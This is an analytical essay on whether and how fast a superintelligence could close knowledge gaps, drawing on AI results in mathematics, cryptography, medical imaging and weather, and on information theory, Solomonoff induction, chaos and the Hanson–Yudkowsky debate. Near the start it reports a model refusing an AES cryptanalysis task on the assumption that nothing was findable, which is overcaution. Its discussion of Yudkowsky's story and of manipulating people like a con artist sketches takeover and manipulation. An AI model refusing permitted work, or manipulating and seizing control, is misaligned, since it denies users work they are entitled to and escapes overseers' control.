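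The model's knowledge at first hindered it. It refused to engage with the task on the grounds that AES was the most-studied cipher of its type, so there was nothing easy to find. A researcher had to prompt it several times to look for new and difficult ideas. Barreto and Price had similar trouble with GPT-5.2, which made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were. In both cases the model had abilities that it didn't use because of its assumptions about the task's difficulty.

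Checking the AES attack took longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it.

### Patterns in existing data

In mathematics and cryptography, a proof or a working attack settles whether a model is right. Data about the physical world can also contain answers that nobody has extracted, but these are statistical regularities, which a model can find even if they are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, calls such real and useful patterns "cloud laws". His main example is language, which researchers tried for decades to reduce to simple principles with little progress, whereas language models learned to use it fluently from examples.

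In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it correctly identified which was which about 97% of the time. Eye specialists had not known that such photographs revealed a patient's sex. The network also estimated patients' ages with an average error of about three years.

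The network found structure in the same pictures that specialists had been looking at for years, but this may reflect more experience with the task rather than better perception in the broad sense. Specialists had little reason to learn to tell a patient's sex from a retina, since they already know it. They had also seen far fewer retinas. A doctor who examined 30 patients a day, 250 days a year, would need 38 years to see as many as the network did in training. A fair comparison would give people the same labelled photographs and tell them the answer after each attempt, as with chick sexing. If they then caught up, experience would explain the difference.

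Some of these patterns may depend on perception in the narrow sense. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists can't do. The networks still succeeded after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays. If the differences in those images were too faint for human eyes, people could not have learned to see them with any amount of practice.

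Weather forecasting gives a fairer test, because meteorologists already worked hard to predict storms. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from a reconstruction of several decades of global weather and from records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the first in which the US National Hurricane Center used it, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the leading physics-based models.

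A physics-based model uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate the weather forward in small steps. A learned model goes directly from one state of the atmosphere to a much later one, so it needs far less computation. GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind weather model, produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip, while conventional forecasts take hours on a supercomputer. The learned model's advantage therefore can't come from taking more steps per forecast. It seems to predict a storm's path by recognising patterns, much as a chess master spots a threat.

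As with chess, that recognition comes from stored experience. A forecaster who studied ten storms a year would need 500 years to study as many as the model did. The reconstruction of past weather also depends on human knowledge, because meteorologists produce it by running a physics-based model and correcting it with observations. The hurricane model therefore learned partly from an existing program, as the chess transformer did from Stockfish's evaluations. Unlike the transformer, it surpassed the kind of program that helped produce its training data. The real observations in the data probably made this possible.

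Smith argues that such discoveries depend on a machine's ability to handle vast amounts of data, not on its being more intelligent than a person. The retina and hurricane models partly support this, since neither can reason about a new problem and both needed very large training sets. But the data alone were not enough, because hospitals and weather services had held similar records for years. Someone had to build a network that could find the pattern, and a better network might find it with fewer examples.

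Good performance by experts in a field is weak evidence that its data hold nothing more. Eye specialists couldn't tell men's retinas from women's, even though the information was there. This is a reason to be cautious about the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict in many fields, such as the results of elections. They may be right about elections.

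### Models that know only the past

A more direct way to test whether a mind can reach new knowledge from old is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and see whether it can make later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested using a cutoff of 1911 and testing whether the model could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Researchers have begun to build such models, including Ranke-4B, which was trained on text written before 1914.

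No result from such a model has settled the question yet. Modern models learn from much more text than survives from before 1914, so a failure might mean only that the model was too weak. A success would be unconvincing if later text had slipped into the training data, for instance in the introduction to a modern edition of an old book. A question can also give away the most difficult idea, as when someone asks whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time.

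Whether a model could make a discovery from earlier texts alone also depends on the discovery. General relativity was to some extent derivable, because Einstein worked largely from existing theory and a few known observations. A model could not have learned from texts written before 1928 that a particular mould kills bacteria, because nobody had yet observed it.

Open problems in mathematics serve as a test of this kind, because a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 used ten research questions whose answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. AI systems solved more than half of them within a week, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Problem 333 shows how carefully researchers have to check that an answer is new. Even a new solution may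 rely on recently published techniques, so these tests can't show how far a model would get with only the knowledge of an earlier century.

### The effect of selecting successes

People hear much more often about the gaps that AI systems closed than about those they failed to close. The table shows how many Erdős problems or other open problems developers tried for each set of published results. The number for August comes from a rumour that Persiflage (2026) passed on in *OpenAI, updated* and considered plausible.

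| Attempt | Problems tried | Problems with new results | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about 500 | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the problems differed in difficulty and OpenAI's 372 results include partial solutions. OpenAI's October rate for full solutions alone was about 6%. The figure of three hours of computing per result excludes failed attempts. If each failed attempt took as long as a successful one, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for every problem on which it made progress.

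Solving 9% of 4,000 major open problems is far beyond what any person could do, and the low success rate doesn't make the proofs less valid. But on these figures, most attempts would fail, so someone who needs the answer to one specific question can't assume that a model will find it in three hours.

Selection also affects which explanation looks best. If a model succeeds mainly where a known technique from a distant field happens to work, a list of its successes will make breadth of knowledge look all-important. The failures might show that the model lacks something else, but developers publish little about them. Henry Wilton, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, complained that OpenAI had not shared how it chose its problems or how often it failed. An overall success rate answers only part of that complaint, because it doesn't show what the unsolved problems had in common. OpenAI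 published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its results.

Even the problems that developers try are atypical. Most of Erdős's problems come from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done particularly well. Anthropic likewise chose to describe its strongest attacks in detail. Its attempts on several other well-known ciphers and related functions brought improvements of less than a factor of ten.

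Some of the evidence is less affected by selection bias. djbinder's top 100 ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so the 32 resolved problems come from a list that doesn't depend on where AI succeeded. Hurricane forecasts are even less affected, because forecasters have to publish them before anyone knows where the storm will go, and bad forecasts count as much as good ones.

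## Theoretical limits on what can be inferred from given evidence

The retina network showed that evidence can contain far more information than experts get out of it, but the amount is always limited. Information theory measures that amount, and therefore how much a mind could gain from better perception in the broad sense.

### Counting evidence in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely. More generally, learning that something with probability p has happened provides log₂(1/p) bits. *How Much Evidence Does It Take* gives the example of four possible outcomes with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Learning that the last one occurred provides three bits, because its probability was 1/8, or ½ × ½ × ½.

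Suppose exactly one of N equally likely hypotheses is true. A well-chosen yes/no question rules out half of them, so three questions are enough to narrow eight hypotheses to one. In general, identifying the true hypothesis takes log₂ N bits. For a million hypotheses, that is 19.9 bits, or about 20 questions. No mind, however intelligent, can reliably identify the true one with only ten questions, because ten yes/no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 hypotheses.

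Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever answer is right. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, describes the same situation as a disk drive that flips each bit with probability f, a model called the binary symmetric channel. The most that one such test can yield is:

bits per test = 1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

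With f = 0.1, this comes to 0.53 bits per test, so a mind needs about 38 tests to single out one hypothesis from a million, and a few more to be almost certain.

Suppose a mind also misreads a tenth of the results. It gets the wrong answer when either the test or the reading is wrong, but not both, since two errors cancel out. That happens 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Each test now yields 0.32 bits, so the mind needs about 62 tests. The table extends the calculation to minds that misread more often.

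| Results misread | Wrong answers overall | Bits per test | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.32 | 62 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.12 | 168 |
| 40% | 42% | 0.019 | about 1,075 |

Better perception is therefore an advantage, and a very large one over a mind that reads test results very poorly. But if a mind already misreads only a tenth of the results, reading them perfectly would cut the number of tests it needs by only about 40%, to 38. Getting below 38 would require a more accurate test.

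Stored knowledge can reduce the number further. A mind that already knew enough to rule out all but 1,000 of the million hypotheses would need only about 19 tests. Speed doesn't appear in the formula, but it can make up for poor perception. If the mind reads each recorded result three times and goes with the majority, it misreads only 2.8% of them and needs about 43 tests. Rereading works only if the mind's mistakes are random. A medical student who doesn't know what a nodule looks like may misread the same X-ray every time.

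All these figures assume that the mind chooses its questions perfectly. The choice of questions can matter far more than how well the mind reads the answers. Even with a test that never errs, a mind that asks about one hypothesis at a time needs about 500,000 questions on average, compared with 20 if each question halves the possibilities.

### What processing can and can't add

The limit of 38 tests illustrates a general theorem called the data-processing inequality. If a mind can learn about a subject only through certain evidence, processing that evidence cannot add information about the subject.

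Suppose a security camera records a blurred number plate. Software can sharpen the picture until the letters look crisp, but if two different plates would have produced the same blur, no software can determine from the picture which plate it was. It might still guess well if it also has a record showing that one of the two plates was never issued. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the record is a second source of information. So what a mind can conclude from a picture depends on what it already knew.

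Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the standard measures of information are misleading when applied to minds with limited computing power. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short. By the standard measures, its trained network contains hardly any information beyond those two things, yet nobody can play like AlphaZero after just reading the rules. The measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, which could work out the best move in every position instantly from the rules alone. Any real mind gains something by working out the consequences of what it already knows, as mathematicians do when they prove a theorem from familiar axioms.

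Limited computing power can also prevent a mind from extracting information that the evidence contains. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose it turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits of output. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed and find the right one. A machine that tried a trillion seeds a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. If the generator is as secure as cryptographers believe the best ones are, there is no practical shortcut, and even a superintelligence couldn't find the pattern.

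Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is roughly how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that observer. In their example, Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by simulating every cell, but a limited one does better to learn about the shapes that emerge, such as "gliders", which travel across the grid in a predictable way. Gliders aren't part of the rules, so the limited observer has to learn more than the rules contain. Chess masters' chunks, which are familiar patterns of pieces, are useful for the same reason, since no player can calculate every possible continuation.

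### An ideal learner

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a learner with no such limits. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain how it works. The learner considers every possible computer program and keeps those whose output begins with the data it has seen so far. It gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict what comes next, it compares the weights of the programs that continue in different ways:

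probability that s comes next = total weight of programs that output the data followed by s / total weight of programs that output the data

For instance, someone walking past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 will expect the next to be 4, but it could be 5 if the council numbered the houses with 1 followed by the primes. If the program for that scheme is 20 bits longer than the program for ordinary counting, the learner gives it about a millionth of the weight it gives counting. The learner doesn't rule the scheme out, and the scheme's share of the weight will rise sharply if the next house is number 5.

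People use a similar preference for simplicity. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that the right answer in Raven's matrices continues the simplest pattern that fits, so the test measures a person's ability to compare the complexity of explanations as well as to spot patterns.

Solomonoff's learner makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program could have produced. Suppose a 100-bit program generates an endless string of 0s and 1s, and the learner always guesses the symbol predicted by the programs with more total weight. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong symbol drop out. The total starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below the true program's weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it can halve at most 100 times. The learner therefore makes at most 100 mistakes. *Nonparametric General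 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a looser limit of about 1.4 mistakes per bit of the program.

The more complex the source of the data, the more mistakes even the ideal learner may make. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats a single picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound allows for about a million mistakes. Nearly all of them would come during the first showing, because the learner would have no earlier data from which to predict the picture's contents. At each stage, the bound on further mistakes depends on how many bits it takes to describe the rest of the sequence, given what the learner has already seen.

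No computer can run this procedure, because no general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing for an hour will ever print another symbol. A computer can therefore approximate the weights, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is.

No computable procedure can be as general as this one. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a prediction program could eventually get every computable pattern right. An opponent could run that program at each step, see which symbol it assigns the higher probability, and write down the other one. The opponent's rule is itself computable, but the program never learns it. A superintelligence that runs on computers would therefore also fail to learn some computable patterns, although it might never encounter them.

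The preference for simplicity also has a problem, because a program's length depends on the programming language. For any complicated string, someone could design a language in which a one-bit program prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such languages as contrived and think the choice between natural ones makes little difference, though they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Sterkenburg points out that the theory justifies every version of the learner equally, so any argument that one language is the most natural has to come from outside the theory.

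They also disagree about how useful the ideal is. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess, which no computer can work out but programs approximate well enough to beat the world champion. Sterkenburg replies that with a suitable choice of language, any prediction program counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's learner, so telling researchers to approximate it gives them little guidance. The bound on mistakes still holds, but his objection makes it a poor guide to how well any real mind will do.

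### Three frames of a falling apple

The most famous claim about how much an ideal reasoner could infer comes from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern that encodes a picture of about 4 million bits. Another picture follows every ten years. People work out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and then deduce its physics. They eventually realise that the senders live in that space and are rather slow-witted. Humanity secretly learns how to manipulate the senders and takes control of their world.

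Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using the evidence of his senses efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still consider Newton's theory more likely, but it would be seriously considering Einstein's. He accepts that there are limits, since one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks people wrongly assume that these limits must be close to what they are used to.

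The story is at least as much about speed as about perception. Humanity's takeover lasts half a billion years for the people involved and three days for the senders, so people are about 60 billion times faster. Even so, thinking isn't enough to settle which theory is better. After years of work on the first picture, two theories survive, and only the second picture shows which is better. The third picture forces a major revision of the equations.

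titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that a few frames of an apple fit far too many theories. The apple might be falling because masses attract each other. But the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, objects might simply accelerate by nature, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. The explanation in terms of mass is also the least obvious, because it requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture.

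Watching two apples fall side by side wouldn't reveal the gravitational pull between them. According to titotal, this pull would move two 100-gram apples half a metre apart by about a tenth of a nanometre in ten seconds. The correct figure is just over one nanometre, but no webcam could detect that either. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times as much force. Henry Cavendish needed a delicate balance, shielded from air currents, to measure such a weak attraction in the 1790s.

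Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity under consideration by the third frame. If that means only that the theory is among its hypotheses, the claim is true of Solomonoff's learner, but the frames are irrelevant. The learner considers every computable hypothesis before it sees any evidence. The claim is interesting only if the frames make general relativity much more probable than most of its rivals.

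An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7 million bits, while a program for the equations of general relativity would probably need only some thousands. But very few of the bits in the frame carry information about gravity. Over a fall of one metre, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by less than a nanometre, and a pixel might cover a millimetre. Both theories therefore predict the same frames, so the frames provide no evidence for one over the other. If general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, Solomonoff's learner will start with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 against it and still have the same odds after the third frame.

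The apple's motion doesn't establish much even about falling. Any three positions at three moments fit some constant acceleration, so testing whether the acceleration is constant takes at least four frames. More frames would settle that, but they could never rule out that the apple is inside an accelerating spaceship. Einstein built general relativity on the principle that no experiment inside a small enough room can distinguish gravity from acceleration.

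A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the apple's fall is the least informative part of the picture. Shadows, reflections and colours depend on the laws of light, and physicists came to relativity by thinking about light. titotal agrees that a superintelligence could probably infer from two frames that the apple is a solid object in three-dimensional space, which is impressive for a mind that has never seen anything. But each further inference depends on unknown quantities, such as the stiffness of a blade of grass or the temperature of the light source. titotal also reveals that the pictures in the post were computer graphics made by software that did not model relativity, so a mind that confidently deduced Einstein's theory from them would have been right about our universe only by luck.

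titotal therefore has the better of the argument about the apple. Yudkowsky's broader point survives, because it is still true that people overlook most of what their senses tell them. A superintelligence in the real world would also have centuries of recorded experiments to read, and those are much better evidence about gravity than an apple.

### Forecasts that precision can't extend far

More observations usually improve predictions, but much less when small errors grow quickly. Heninger and Johnson define a chaotic system as one in which uncertainty grows exponentially with time. Their main example is weather, where forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days a simulation does worse than assuming the average weather for the time of year.

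If errors double at a regular rate, the length of a useful forecast is:

forecast length = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days and starts at 1/32 of the size that would make the forecast useless. The forecast lasts ten days, because the error has to double five times to reach that size. Halving the initial error extends the forecast to 12 days. Making every measurement 1,000 times as precise extends it to about 30 days, and a million times as precise to about 50. Multiplying precision by a given factor therefore adds the same number of days each time, whether the forecaster is a person or a superintelligence.

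Heninger and Johnson note that weather forecasts have improved at a steady rate. They suspect that exponential growth in computing power has been offset by forecasting getting exponentially harder with every extra day ahead. Improvement also has a limit, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow perfectly precise measurements, and in a chaotic system uncertainty about atoms can grow until it affects things people can see.

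Forecasters may not have reached the limit yet. Google DeepMind's hurricane model beat the leading physics-based models, so there was more to extract from the existing measurements. Heninger and Johnson accept that a mind can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when it can't predict the details. For example, we can look up how often it rains in London in November, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, though in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

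Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Their argument applies best to precise, long-term control. A con artist doesn't need to know what a victim will do next month if he can watch the victim's reactions and adjust his story as he goes. A farmer with a greenhouse has less need for a long-range weather forecast. A capable mind would look for plans like these, which don't depend on distant predictions.

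### Are people already close to the limit?

In March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet argued that human intelligence may already be close to its limit. He describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", apparently meaning the efficiency with which a mind turns information into skill. On this view, making a mind more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, which leaves little to improve once the ball is nearly spherical. Chollet accepts that clever people haven't quite reached the optimum and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thinks people can mostly get those advantages from external tools.

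In the worked example, a mind that misreads a tenth of the results gets 60% of the information that a perfect reader would (0.32 bits out of 0.53), so it has little room to improve, while a mind that misreads 40% of them gets only about 3%. Chollet's claim is in effect that clever people in most fields are more like the first mind than the second. Information theory can't determine which they resemble, so the question has to be settled field by field.

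Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on irreducible error, the error that remains even when a forecaster makes perfect use of the evidence. Suppose that in a set of close elections, all the available evidence gives each favourite a 70% chance. A perfect forecaster who always picks the favourite will be right about 70% of the time. People who are already right 67% of the time can therefore gain only three percentage points from greater intelligence.

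It is hard to know when a field's remaining error is irreducible. If good forecasters using different methods reach about the same accuracy, they may have hit that limit, or they may all be missing the same thing, as the eye specialists were with retinas. The limit also depends on the available evidence, so a new opinion poll can lower the minimum error without anyone becoming more intelligent.

The argument fails in mathematics, because the axioms already determine whether a proof works and no new data is needed. AI systems resolved many famous open problems in 2026, which they couldn't have done if mathematicians had been close to the limit of what they could derive. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, makes a similar distinction. He argues that a smarter reasoner can better fill the gaps between known facts in well-behaved fields such as mathematics and programming, but can't produce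 new facts. He thinks most of what matters depends on complex systems that aren't so well behaved.

Smith suggested in 2025 that people might be near the maximum possible ability at some things, such as judging what to eat or which films are best. He thinks AI could transform the world even if that is true. One reason is that AI systems, unlike human experts, can be copied. His other reasons concern information that people have collectively but can't combine.

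Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chip-making machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss knows how the company does it. Each employee has learned different tricks, often without noticing, so a competitor couldn't acquire the method by stealing documents or hiring a few people. This is learned recognition spread across a workforce. Smith suggests that an AI system could learn such skills from sensors and recordings of everyone at work. It would take in far more than any employee could, but wouldn't have to be cleverer than any of them.

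Smith's idea of cloud laws, regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp, is a direct reply to Chollet. Chollet thinks groups of people with good tools can match a machine's other advantages. Smith objects that a group can use a pattern only if one member can grasp it and explain it to the others, while a machine can use a pattern that nobody could explain.

In Solomonoff's terms, a cloud law is a regularity whose shortest program is very long, but still much shorter than the data it accounts for. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, while the shortest accurate description of how people use English might fill many books, though it would still be far shorter than everything ever written in English. The bound on mistakes implies that such a long law may take an enormous amount of data to learn, which would explain why language models need so much text. The bound also suggests that people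 could be close to optimal at finding short laws from small amounts of data and still miss most of the long ones.

Language is Smith's best example so far, and he offers economics, politics and turbulence only as possibilities. Some of these may turn out to be chaotic, and if so, a larger memory would add little. A system that follows a long law and a chaotic system can look equally patternless to a person. The practical way to tell them apart is to train a model on past data and see whether it predicts what happens next.

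## How fast a superintelligence could close knowledge gaps under each account

A mind that has learned all it can from existing data has to collect more, and greater intelligence can't make a year-long experiment finish in a week. The three accounts differ on how much this would slow a superintelligence down. On the speed account, it would soon spend nearly all its time waiting for results. On the knowledge account, it could skip experiments whose results it already knew. On the perception account, in the broad sense, it would learn more from each experiment and so need fewer.

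### A faster mind in an unchanged world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described several forms of superintelligence in a 2014 book. One of them, a speed superintelligence, does what a human mind can do, but much faster, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to one of the book's chapters. Electronic components can be about ten million times as fast as neurons, and can communicate about two million times as fast. A whole mind would gain less than that if each of its thoughts took more steps than a human thought does, but even a mind 1,000 times as fast as a person would do 40 years of thinking in about two weeks.

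Some forecasts go further, because faster minds could design faster computers. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that starts from computing speed doubling about every two years. If AI systems do the research, speed should double after every two subjective years of their work. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. If this pattern continues, the intervals add up to four years, after which computers would in theory be infinitely fast. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably rule that out, but they allow a very large increase.

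Yudkowsky's argument treats chip research as pure thinking. If half of the first two years were spent building and testing chips, and that half never got faster, the doublings would take 2 years, then 1.5, then 1.25, and never less than 1. Better factories could speed up the building and testing, but constructing them would also take time.

Hutter also argues that a faster mind in an unchanged world isn't simply a more intelligent one. If an agent and its environment speed up equally, the agent can't tell the difference. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between observations, so its decisions should improve. But to the agent, the world has slowed down and supplies less information per hour of thought. Hutter thinks there may be a limit to how much a mind can do with so little information.

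He adds that people are more intelligent than dogs for reasons other than speed. He also doubts that a program is more intelligent than another that always gives the same answers but takes longer. The distinction is less clear in practice, because many programs, including chess engines, give better answers when they have more time.

### A model of research time

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares the problem to shopping. A grocery trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

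We can treat research the same way. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for 20 equally long experiments, which it runs one after another. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real project. If a new mind takes over, the formula is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5/s + 0.5 × n/20)

If a new mind thinks 1,000 times as fast as an existing mind but has to wait for 20 experiments, and that waiting takes half of the time the existing mind needed in total, the speed-up is 1 / (0.0005 + 0.5), or about 2. A mind a million times as fast would do almost no better, because the experiments would take just as long.

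How much faster thinking speeds up a project depends heavily on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking took up 90% of the project, a mind that thought 1,000 times faster would finish about ten times as fast. In pure mathematics, it could finish 1,000 times as fast. AI's recent successes in mathematics are therefore a poor guide to how quickly it could advance a field that depends on experiments.

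### Hanson's case for accumulated knowledge

The economist Robin Hanson thinks capability comes mostly from accumulated content, meaning all the specific things a mind knows and can do. He debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts ("foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself explosively). Yudkowsky thought one project might discover a powerful insight into how to think, build it into an AI system, and use that system to find further insights. Within weeks, he thought, the system might learn more than the rest of the world put together.

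Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these inventions don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

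Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. A better mouse makes a programmer slightly more efficient but leaves her brain as it was, whereas an AI system that improves its own design changes the thing that does the improving. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how many big improvements there are to find, which was the main point in dispute.

Yudkowsky also argued that people completely dominate chimpanzees, their closest relatives, which suggests that a change in brain design can matter enormously. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) replied that our main advantage was culture, because language let people accumulate one another's discoveries. He said chimpanzees don't hold even simple jobs because, like most animals, they refuse to take orders. That may be true, but it hardly explains why none has learned algebra, so access to human knowledge evidently isn't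 enough without a brain that can absorb it.

Hanson's forecast is gradual in the sense that no single project leaves everyone else behind, but progress could still be fast. The world economy has been doubling about every 15 years, and Hutter reports that Hanson suggested superhuman machines might make it double every month or even every week. Knowledge gaps would then close very quickly, with thousands of organisations sharing the work.

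The record since 2008 supports Hanson on one point and Yudkowsky on another. Language models depend on an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would have expected, but they learn from it through one general method, without engineers building each skill separately. In 2008 Hanson admired Cyc, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him on Lenat's view that AI systems learn slowly "mainly because they know so little". Cyc later accumulated a great deal of knowledge but still didn't learn quickly.

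In the model, knowledge helps by making some experiments unnecessary. If the new mind already knows the results of eight of the 20 experiments, it needs to run only 12 and finishes the project about 3.3 times as fast. Most of that gain also requires speed, because a mind with the same knowledge that thought at human speed would finish only 1.25 times as fast.

### Deutsch and what people can understand in principle

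The physicist David Deutsch holds a more radical version of the knowledge account. In *David Deutsch* (Patel, 2022), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that a human brain can run any program, limited only by its speed and memory, and that people could extend both with whatever technology a superintelligence uses. He attributes differences between people, except those caused by brain damage, to their "software", which includes their knowledge, culture and interests. For example, a man who would like to speak Mandarin may never want it enough to do the work of learning it, although nothing in his brain prevents him.

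*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch says that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can help us overcome it, as pencil and paper do. If the obstacle is anything else, he thinks Rees is in effect appealing to the supernatural. On this view, people could eventually understand anything a superintelligence discovered.

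Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch answered that the cause could be some unknown feature of how adults treat children who look or behave alike. He also accepts that genes may supply some of the software a person starts with, though he thinks people can change it. His explanation for the twins' similarity is possible but hard to test, because he proposes no specific feature.

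Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle, we would still know little about how long it would take them. A processor can carry out a billion simple steps in about a second. A person doing one step per second with pencil and paper, without sleeping, would need 32 years. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) similarly objects that computers able to run the same programs in theory differ greatly in what they can do, because their speed and memory are finite.

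A person can also follow each step of a procedure without understanding it. One reader of the Deutsch passages pointed out that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it and couldn't have worked out the method again if he forgot it. Deutsch could reply that the child only lacked further knowledge. But if that knowledge takes decades to acquire, a superintelligence that already has it will be far ahead for as long as anyone alive would care about.

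### Knowledge that improves reasoning

Hanson and Yudkowsky tended to treat knowledge and reasoning as rivals, but each can produce more of the other. In 2025 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt described this as a loop:

1. A system starts with some knowledge, such as a Go program's sense of which moves look promising.
2. It uses that knowledge to guide its reasoning about a new problem.
3. It comes up with a new idea, or takes an action and observes the result.
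4. It adds what it has learned to its store, so that its next round of reasoning starts from better knowledge.

AlphaGo repeated this loop millions of times, learning first from human games and then from games against itself. This was possible because the rules of Go determine who has won. Cotton-Barratt thought the language models of early 2025 were close to completing the loop but were held back by unclear feedback and the huge range of possible ideas. Proof checkers have since provided clear feedback in mathematics, but a biologist has nothing comparable for testing a new theory of ageing.

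Cotton-Barratt imagined two unrealistic systems to show how far a system's level of knowledge can differ from its level of reasoning ability. One is a naive genius with an IQ of perhaps 300 that knows only what people knew in the year 600. The other reasons about as well as a 2025 language model, or slightly better, but has learned everything that civilisation would discover in the next few hundred years.

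The naive genius could get a long way in geometry, since Euclid's axioms were already 900 years old. It might also see that some accepted medical theories contradicted one another. But it could not have learned what lived in the Americas by reasoning about the books of Europe and Asia. The second system could tell us how to cure many diseases, which would make it much more useful to anyone who needs a cure this year, but it could not extend that knowledge very far itself.

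If the naive genius's memory resets after every conversation, it will have to keep rediscovering the same things. If it can store its results and run experiments, it can start the loop of accumulating knowledge and may eventually overtake the second system. Cotton-Barratt also describes a further loop in which a system discovers better ways to reason. He expects it would usually need to accumulate a lot of ordinary knowledge before each such discovery, and he thinks the ordinary loop alone could transform the world.

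The research-time model illustrates how such a loop might build up. Suppose each project's findings make a tenth of the next one's experiments unnecessary. If the first project needs 20 experiments, the eighth will need fewer than ten.

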